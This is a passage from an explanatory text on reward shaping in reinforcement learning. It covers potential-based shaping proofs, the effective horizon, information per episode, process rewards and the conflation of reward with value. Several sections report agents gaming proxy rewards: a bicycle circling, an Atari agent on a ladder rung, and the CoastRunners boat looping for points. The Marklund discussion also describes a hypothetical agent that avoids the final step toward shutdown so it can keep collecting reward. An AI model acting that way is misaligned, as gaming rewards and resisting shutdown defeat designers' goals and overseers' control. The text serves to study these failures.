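Even well-directed exploration may have to visit every state once, but a designer often knows enough to rule many of them out. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed how much this knowledge speeds up learning in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*.

They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and gave it a rough estimate $\tilde{V}(s)$ of the best return available from each state. The true value can be at most $\beta$ times the estimate, with $\beta \geq 1$. The modified algorithm scales its exploration bonuses using the estimate, so it spends less time on states with low estimated returns. It also caps the value it computes for each state at $\beta \tilde{V}(s)$.

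The cap can remove whole regions from the search. Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.9, and turning right leads to a state with an estimate of 0.4. With $\beta = 1.5$, that state is worth at most 0.6. After a few visits the algorithm stops turning right, and so stops visiting any states it can reach only that way. If the estimate were 0.7, the cap would be 1.05, too high to rule out turning right. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term in the amount of experience needed to learn depends on the number of states left after this pruning, which may be far smaller than the total.

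They tested the method in small mazes with a single reward at the goal. The hints were the true state values, each distorted by a random factor. The algorithm usually learned fastest with both changes, and the cap contributed more than the scaled bonuses. Hints helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor, with the goal on one side and many useless states on the other. They helped much less when it started at one end, because all exploration then led towards the goal. Poor hints did little harm in an open grid unless they were very inaccurate, but they slowed learning considerably in corridors, where few routes lead to the goal.

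The theorem supports the common practice of giving a learner hints, with two reservations. Gupta and colleagues built their hints from the correct solution, which a designer normally doesn't have. Their algorithm also uses the hints to limit exploration, whereas designers usually add shaping rewards to the original reward and train an ordinary algorithm on the sum.

### The effective horizon

Popular algorithms explore less cleverly than the ones in these theorems, mostly by trying actions at random. Yet they solve many tasks that would take random search longer than the age of the universe. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know which tasks these are.

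They collected 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. Horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps. They listed every state and transition in each task to calculate the exact values. They then trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), for five million steps each. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

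PPO was more likely to solve a task if an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return when every later action is random. This was true of 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 80 of these, but only 15 of the other 51. Random play does badly overall, but in many games it does slightly better after a good move than after a bad one, and the learner can learn from that difference.

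The effective horizon measures how far a task is from this favourable case. Imagine a simple planner that tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, plays on at random $m$ times after each, and picks the first action of the best sequence. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the planner an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k \left( k + \log_A m_k \right)$$

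and the planner needs $T^2 A^H$ steps in total. With two actions, a lookahead of one step and 32 continuations, $H$ is $1 + 5 = 6$. For a task of ten steps, that makes 6,400 steps in total.

Laidlaw and colleagues work out the effective horizon in three cases. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the real one, and learning is exponentially slow. If every correct action earns a reward immediately, the effective horizon is close to 1 and hardly depends on the length of the task. If the agent collects the same rewards but receives them all at the end, the effective horizon stays just as short, because a good first move still raises the average return of the random play that follows.

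Learning from a terminal reward is therefore not necessarily slow. A student who gets only a total score after a hundred questions can still learn by repeated attempts which answers raise it, but one who is told only whether all hundred were right has almost no chance. This result concerns the search for good actions and ignores logarithmic factors. The delayed version may still be harder for a learner that estimates values one step at a time.

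For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives an estimate of about $10^{25}$ training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which with three actions gives an estimate of roughly 184 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across all tasks that PPO solved, the estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO took, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For DQN the figures were 0.74 and 0.15. The effective-horizon estimates were about as accurate as using one algorithm's results to predict the other's, which gave a correlation of 0.77.

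The evidence on shaping is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the grid worlds with shaping rewards and compared the predicted and actual changes in learning time. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, where a rival measure reached 0.70. These results suggest that the effective horizon captures only part of shaping's effect, although the paper describes the prediction as accurate. The effective horizon also doesn't account for a network's ability to generalise from one state to another, and the experiments included no tasks with random transitions.

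### Bits per episode

Another way to estimate the cost is to ask how much information a reward carries. A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

This gives 1 bit per episode at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent, 0.08 at 1 per cent and 0.011 at 0.1 per cent. Rare successes are informative, but nearly all episodes are failures the learner could have predicted. The function is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per episode.

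The sealed lock has 1,024 possible combinations, so identifying the right one takes 10 bits of information. The first attempt provides about 0.011 bits. When each correct step earns a reward, every test of an unknown action provides one bit, so ten tests are enough. The agent uses the rest of the 37.5 steps to walk back and correct mistakes.

For language models, a terminal reward provides even less information per token, because one result covers a long answer. With a success rate of 1 per cent and 23,000 tokens per answer, the result provides about 3.5 millionths of a bit per token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a model trained to predict text learns something from every token, while one trained on outcomes must write a complete answer before it gets any feedback. In *RL Is Even More Information Inefficient Than You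 Thought* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stressed the importance of the success rate. If a model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, showing it that answer provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. At a success rate of 1 per cent this is 6.6 bits, 82 times as much as a pass-or-fail result provides, while at 50 per cent both provide one bit.

Some experimental results are consistent with this. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the company Thinking Machines tested a method that freezes a model's weights and trains only a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training even a very small set worked as well as training the whole model. The company attributes this to outcome rewards providing so little information that a few weights can store it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how many weights needed training, not how many bits the model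 learned.

Bits per episode are not a direct measure of learning speed. Pretraining on text gives the model a usable success rate on many problems before reinforcement learning starts. Raising that rate from 1 to 50 per cent makes each result about twelve times as informative and reduces the number of GRPO groups that contribute no gradient. Bits also differ in usefulness. Many of the bits in ordinary text concern the choice between two synonyms, while a pass or fail shows whether the model's own approach works. Agents can also learn from information other than the reward, as the agent that opened the visible lock within 65 steps did from where its actions took it.

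A robotics experiment suggests that learners don't even use all the information that outcomes provide. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a classifier to tell apart the situations and actions that occur in successful and failed episodes. They then added a reward for those more typical of success:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \cdot \text{clip}\left( \log \frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)} \right)$$

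Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the frequencies of an action in a given situation among successes and failures, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra reward, and clipping limits its size. An action four times as frequent among successes as among failures gets $\log 4$, or about 1.39, before weighting. Tsao and colleagues report that the extra reward made fine-tuning a pretrained robot model roughly twice as fast as training on the outcome alone, and let robots learn some tasks on which outcome-only training failed.

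The classifier learned only from recorded episodes and their pass-or-fail results, so the designers supplied no new information about the task. The gain came from making better use of the successes the robots already had.

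## When do intermediate rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it could keep earning reward by driving in circles. It did this around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

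Klassen reproduces the mistake with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the fourth. Each step between positions has a reward of −1, the step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting, so the direct route has a return of 97. If we add 3 to the reward for each forward step between positions, the direct route's return rises to 106, but the agent can also step forward and back forever, gaining 2 − 1 = 1 each time. If we bend the row into a ring, so that stepping from the fourth position to the first also counts as forward, the example is closer to the bicycle, and the agent can circle forever, gaining 2 per step.

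The remedy is to subtract on the way back the bonus the agent earned on the way out. The designer can assign the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and make the bonus for each step the change in value. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. In the ring, the step from the fourth position to the first subtracts 9, which cancels the three gains and leaves a total reward of −4 for a full lap.

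### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, its potential, and adds the following shaping reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are optimal with and without this extra reward. This holds for any potential that is a function of the state, even a badly chosen one.

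Adding up the shaping rewards of an episode shows why. The agent gains a state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The agent cannot change the potential of its starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return if the last state has a potential of zero, or if the task never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to zero.

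This fixes the distance scheme from the corridor with the key, which gave the agent a higher total reward for ignoring the key (−36) than for opening the door (−41). If we instead use minus the distance to the door as a potential, with no discounting and a potential of zero at the end of every episode, shaping adds exactly 9 to each episode's total reward. With the usual +1 for opening the door, the quickest solution gets 10, and waiting at the locked door gets 9.

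*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that an agent can earn shaping rewards in a loop. Suppose an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10, and $\gamma = 0.99$. It receives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step, which looks like a reward for idling. Over an endless episode, these rewards have a discounted sum of 10. But the agent would collect the same discounted total from that state whatever it did, so idling gives it no advantage.

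### The proof, and its converse

Klassen's version of the proof starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action under optimal play. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \right]$$

where $R$ is the task's own reward and the average is over the possible next states. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ outside the maximum and subtract $\Phi(s')$ inside it:

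$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big( Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s') \big) \right]$$

This is again a Bellman equation, with $R + F$ as the reward and $Q^* - \Phi$ as the values. The optimal values in the shaped task are therefore $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Shaping subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the value of every action in a state, so it does not change which action is best.

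The same relation holds for the values of any fixed policy. A policy whose expected return is 0.1 below the optimum in the original task is also 0.1 below the optimum in the shaped task, so a policy that is close to optimal under the shaped rewards is equally close under the original ones.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from a positive linear rescaling of the rewards, any change that isn't based on a potential "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Potential-based rewards are therefore the only additions that are safe for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works. A designer who does know may be able to add other rewards without changing the best behaviour. In the corridor, for example, the 0.5 for first picking up the key isn't the change in a potential that returns to zero, yet opening the door remains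 the best behaviour. But suppose the agent only has time either to fetch a key that fits nothing or to try a door that opens 40 per cent of the time. The same bonus then makes fetching the useless key the better choice, because it earns 0.5 against an expected 0.4 for trying the door.

### What makes a good potential

The theorem guarantees that a potential does no lasting harm, but a useful one has to point the agent in the right direction. Ng and colleagues tested this in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, they estimated the value of a state as

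$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

counting the distance in steps along the grid. Each step closer to the goal then adds 1.25. Away from the walls, an attempted move towards the goal earns $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$ in shaping on average, which exactly offsets the cost of the step. An attempted move away has an average total of −2. They compared this potential with one half its size and with no shaping at all.

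In a second experiment, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which made five subgoals. Here they used

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals achieved and $t$ is an estimate of how many steps the whole task takes. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If $t$ is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. They also tried a more carefully tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from these experiments that thinking in potentials can help designers find shaping rewards that are useful in practice.

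Both formulas approximate the optimal value function $V^*$, the return that the agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally. A designer would have to solve the task to know $V^*$ exactly, but using it as the potential would make every state's optimal value in the shaped task zero. In Klassen's row of positions, $V^*$ is 97, 98, 99 and 100. A step forward then earns −1 + 1 = 0, a step back earns −1 − 1 = −2, and the step into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0. These shaped rewards are the TD errors of a perfect value function, so the agent could choose correctly by looking only at the next reward.

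### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that Q-learning gains nothing from these shaping rewards that it couldn't get from better starting values. He compared a learner that starts with values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward with one that starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives no shaping reward.

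Suppose both have the same experience, and the second learner's values are still higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state. Its TD error is

$$\delta' = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[ Q(s',a') + \Phi(s') \big] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where $Q$ stands for the first learner's values. Because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum:

$$\delta' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

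This equals the first learner's TD error, with the shaping reward included. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their values still differ by $\Phi(s)$. In Klassen's row, with a step size of 1/2 and $Q_0 = 0$, the first move from the second position to the third gives both learners an error of 2. The shaped learner's value rises from 0 to 1, and the other learner's rises from 3 to 4.

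The two learners also act alike, provided they choose actions by comparing values within a state. The usual rules do this, whether the learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value or occasionally makes a random move instead. Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning with a table of values, and he notes that it extends to other TD methods and to eligibility traces. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the result holds for neural networks.

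This makes potential-based shaping an exception to the rule that a learner can't correct a misguided intermediate reward. A bad potential acts like a wrong first guess about the values, which the learner gradually corrects through experience. The correction may still take a long time, so a poor potential can be worse than none. Koenig and Simmons had shown how strongly starting values affect the search for a goal, and Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make that search exponentially long.

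### Where the guarantee needs care

The end of an episode causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a designer gives the corridor agent a potential of 2 while it holds the key, with no discounting. Picking up the key earns 2. Opening the door ends the episode, which earns the reward of 1 but takes back the 2, for a total of 1. If the agent keeps the key until time runs out and the program doesn't reset the potential, its total is 2. The designer has to set the potential to zero at every ending, including a time limit, so that running out of time also takes back the 2. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule applies to these cut-off episodes too.

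The same rule explains why a constant bonus per step can lead an agent to delay finishing, as it would in the corridor. A constant reward $c$ is the shaping reward for a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that potential is −100, so a correct shaping scheme would also give the agent a reward of 100 when the episode ends, which a plain bonus omits.

A designer can recommend actions directly by using a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ that depends on the action as well as the state, but this needs a different correction. Shaping then lowers each action's value by that action's potential. If two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the designer gives the better one a potential of 5 and the other 0, their shaped values are 5 and 8. The agent has to add the potentials back before it compares the actions, or it will reject the one the designer recommended.

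*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified this mistake in a method that Harutyunyan, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper, had proposed with colleagues in 2015. The method turns any advice into a potential by learning the potential during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that if the potential started at zero, the agent had nothing to add back. But the sum of the shaping rewards still contains the action's current potential, which learning has by then moved away from zero, so the optimal policy can change. The corrected method preserved the optimal policy but no longer learned faster from good advice. Behboudian and colleagues then let the advice influence the agent's choices directly and gradually reduced that influence to zero. In their tests, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the optimal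 policy when it was misleading.

Potentials can also change over time, for instance because the designer improves them during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses the potential current at each moment:

$$F_k = \gamma \Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The agent then still loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. Bahrpeyma describes how this can go wrong when a learner stores past steps and replays them. Suppose the program keeps the old potential for the state a step left, but recalculates the potential for the state that step entered. The two potentials now come from different times, so the gains and losses no longer cancel. Recalculating both is consistent, but it gives the learner a slightly different problem each time the potential function is revised.

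### The same optimum, but different results

The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaped and unshaped agents will have learned the same policy after a limited number of training steps. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid with the ideal potential, $V^*$. Even so, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps when all values started at −1 or at 1. It learned quickly when they started at zero.

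The reason lies in the first update of each action. Its value rises only if

$$R + F > (1-\gamma)\, Q_{\text{init}}$$

where $Q_{\text{init}}$ is the common starting value. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a start of −1, the threshold is −0.05. With $V^*$ as the potential, the right move earns 0 and a wrong one might earn −0.01. Both exceed the threshold, so an agent that happens to try the wrong move first will prefer it to moves it hasn't tried. With a start of 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even the right move looks disappointing. The agent then has to try everything repeatedly.

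Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant, $b/(\gamma-1)$. This adds $b$ to each shaping reward before the end of the episode without changing which states the potential favours. They choose $b$ to cancel the mismatch between the starting values and the task's usual reward per step. In grid tests with a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values and three shifts, and only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

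When the reward was −1 per step instead, the matching shift was less reliable. For a starting value of zero and $\gamma = 0.95$, the shift lowers every potential by 20, so any ending, including running out of time, gives 20 more reward than before. The agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to the place where time had once run out.

Shifts also mattered for DQN. In Mountain Car, an agent must rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley, and it receives a reward of $-1$ at each step. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, and $b = 1$, which offsets the $-1$ per step, gave the best policies. In theory, all of these agents had the same optimal policy.

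The sign of a shaping reward can mislead a learner when the potential changes gradually. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from a potential of 50 to 50.5 earns $0.99 \times 50.5 - 50 = -0.005$, a small penalty for an improvement. Later rewards make up for it, but a learner that hasn't yet estimated their value is updated only on the penalty.

Robotics researchers often reward desirable states directly instead of using potentials. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The extra rewards were for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned leg joints. Ten agents received these rewards directly, ten received only the changes in them, and ten received neither.

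The potentials made learning only slightly faster, but the results were more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 without shaping. Direct rewards also changed the final behaviour more: robots trained with them ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the others averaged 0.639. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance varied much less for agents trained with potentials. Large direct rewards led agents to sacrifice running performance. A heavily weighted reward for an upright posture was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

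These agents didn't strictly have the theorem's guarantee. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the proper discount of 0.99 in the shaping reward and replaced it with 1. The effect of this change is easy to calculate:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[ \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The expression in brackets is correct potential-based shaping. The rest is a direct reward at one per cent of full strength. This method therefore nearly meets the theorem's conditions, and the comparison tests a practical approximation of potential-based shaping.

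### Correcting a bonus only where it misleads

Some useful intermediate rewards are hard to write as potentials. For example, agents in games with rare rewards often receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and this bonus depends on the whole training history. Such bonuses can change the best policy. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with the popular Random Network Distillation bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

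One way to restore the guarantee that bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged is to let the agent collect them during an episode and subtract them all at the end. Discounting makes this impractical for long episodes, because the final penalty must be large enough to cancel the bonuses after it is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the penalty is about 23,000 times the discounted sum of the bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in Montezuma's Revenge, and the agents never scored a point.

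One proposed method leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which actions look best. The learner estimates future game rewards and future bonuses separately. Suppose the current policy is expected to earn 10 points from the game and 4 from bonuses. An action expected to earn 9 from the game and 6 from bonuses has a total of 15, so it looks better than the policy's average of 14, although it is worse for the game. The method reduces the action's bonus by slightly more than 1, which puts its total just below the average. If the action's bonuses were worth only 4.5, its total would be 13.5 and the method would change nothing. When an action is good for the game but poor in bonuses, the method raises its bonus where necessary.

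The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based shaping rules out. This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' converse result, because the method's value estimates contain knowledge about the environment. The proof for this method assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that a small change would clearly improve.

Forbes and colleagues ran most methods 20 times. A version that phased in the corrections as the estimates improved scored higher than the uncorrected bonus ($p = 0.038$). All versions scored higher than a method that faded the bonus to zero, which did well early but collapsed as the bonus disappeared. The results come from a single game, and the statistical evidence for the advantage over the uncorrected bonus is modest. Still, they show that the optimal policy can stay the same while the agent keeps receiving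 a bonus, and that for exploration this may work better than fading the bonus out.

### When process rewards keep the right order

Developers of language model agents often score each step with a process reward and don't use a potential at all. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition under which this is safe. Let $h$ be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has seen and done. Let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h)$ be the actions that allow the highest total process reward from that point, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h)$ the actions that allow the best expected outcome. Every policy that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

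$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h$$

The numbers don't have to match. The process reward can leave some of the best actions out of first place, as long as it never ranks a worse action first, even in a tie. The condition applies to total process reward, so a step can score low if it leads to higher-scoring steps.

A reasonable-looking score can lead an agent to the wrong choice. Suppose two hidden coins either match or don't, a correct answer is worth 1, and each look at a coin subtracts 0.1. Guessing immediately is worth 0.5 on average, while looking at both coins first is worth 0.8. Now score each look by how much it improves the chance of a correct answer, minus 0.1. The first look scores −0.1, because one coin alone reveals nothing about whether they match, and the second scores 0.4. An agent that considers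 only the next score will guess immediately, which scores 0. If later scores count with a discount $\beta$, the first look is worth $-0.1 + 0.4\beta$, so looking at both coins correctly ranks above guessing immediately when $\beta$ exceeds 0.25.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a larger task of the same kind, in which a small transformer chose among tools with different costs to identify a hidden target and the optimal policy could be calculated exactly. Models trained on the outcome came closest to the optimal policy, while models trained on one-step scores came closest to a planner that looks only one step ahead. Adding a potential-based process reward kept the behaviour close to optimal. They also increased the discount factor on later scores from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the models' choices began to agree more with the optimal policy than with the one-step planner. Between 0.90 and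 0.95, the last violations of the condition disappeared from the test histories, and further increases made little difference.

Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary language. But they had written the scoring rules by hand, and the tasks were small enough to check which actions were optimal. When the scorer is learned and the task is open-ended, nobody has a list of the optimal actions, so a developer can't verify the condition directly.

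## What happens when a means is rewarded as an end?

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for moving to a better state and takes the reward back if the agent returns. A designer could instead reward the agent at every step for being in a good state. This uses the same information, but it can make the worst possible behaviour optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in a task with only three states.

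A woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant wrongly assumes that she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant has mistaken a state's value, which includes the rewards that follow it, for the state's own reward.

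### A task with three states

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. It can try to move to an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. After one step at the goal it returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step.

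Suppose $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. The best policy is always to move on. A full round then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. In general, the best possible average is

$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon (M-1)}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

The worst policy is to move to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

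Suppose the designer raises the reward of the intermediate state from −1 to 1 to encourage progress. A full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. The best policy is now to stay there, which was the worst policy under the original reward. The goal's reward is still twenty times larger, but the agent can collect it only once every 102 steps. Any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate state, one per cent of the goal's reward, would have the same effect.

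### How much confusion is enough

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward $\hat{r}$ conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $V_*$ is the optimal value function. Because the task never ends, $V_*$ measures how much future rewards exceed the long-run average. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ rescale the proxy and shift it by the same amount in every state, which doesn't change the best policy.

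For the example above, the figures are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20 |

The intermediate state has the lowest reward, but its value is almost as high as the goal's because the goal is only one step away. The altered reward corresponds to a degree of conflation $\beta$ of about 0.10. For these values of $M$ and $\varepsilon$, conflation is harmless until $\beta$ exceeds about 0.06, when the best policy changes.

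In their main theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in every version of this task. For any $\beta$ above zero, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof uses the conditions $\varepsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the second condition requires an $M$ above 900, but the example shows that 20 can be enough.

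They identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. The example becomes harmless without the first property. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded half the time, a round would take four steps and earn 5.25 per step under the altered reward, so moving on would be best again. Removing the second property, for instance by making the agent leave the intermediate state after one step, would let it collect the extra reward only once per round.

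How the designer uses the value function also matters. Using $V_*$ as a potential would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Knox and others on using each action's advantage as the reward. In the example, staying in the intermediate state would then earn about −1.19 and moving on would earn 0, so the best policy would not change. But when the learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents did poorly in several episodic tasks.

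### Learning the mistake from people's choices

Conflation can also arise when no designer writes an intermediate reward. In a common method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program learns a reward function that explains their choices. The program assumes that people choose by the rewards within each clip. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability, the assumed chance of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

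$$\sigma\Big( \sum_{h} \hat{r}(s) - \sum_{h'} \hat{r}(s) \Big)$$

But people also care about where a clip ends, and may prefer one that stops just short of success. Marklund and colleagues model people as adding the value of a clip's final state to the rewards that come before it.

Suppose a person compares two one-step clips that start in the common state, one ending there and the other ending in the intermediate state. The person almost always prefers the second, because the intermediate state's value is 18.6 higher. The program can fit this choice only by giving the intermediate state a reward 18.6 higher than the common state's, although its true reward is 1 lower. A second theorem generalises this result to show that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus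 a constant.

A third theorem applies this to the three-state task. Training on the learned reward produces the worst policy for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1/100$ the right-hand side is about 1.01, and for $\varepsilon = 1/2$ it is about 2.33. The goal's reward therefore doesn't have to be large or especially hard to reach. With the numbers in the table, staying in the intermediate state earns 18.6 per step in learned reward, while a full round averages 0.38. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

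These theorems concern policies that are optimal for the proxy, and the two about the worst outcome apply only to the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorems about learned rewards also assume that people know the true value of each state, which they often don't.

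The closest real example they give comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who in 2018 trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. Instead, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high learned reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests conflation. The task also has both sensitive properties, since the agent can return to the top rung repeatedly, but completing the level ends the game.

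Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients who wash their hands compulsively. Its reward function, learned from the choices of professional therapists, gives some reward for getting a patient to wait a minute before washing. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the policy that earns the most may be to repeat the one-minute exercise and never move on to longer waits. In the second, people want to shut down an agent. If the agent earns reward for steps towards shutdown, it may avoid the last step so it can keep taking the earlier ones.

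### The boat and the brick

The best-known case of an agent collecting the wrong reward is the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and wanted it to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The reward was the game's score, which increases when the boat hits targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

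The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

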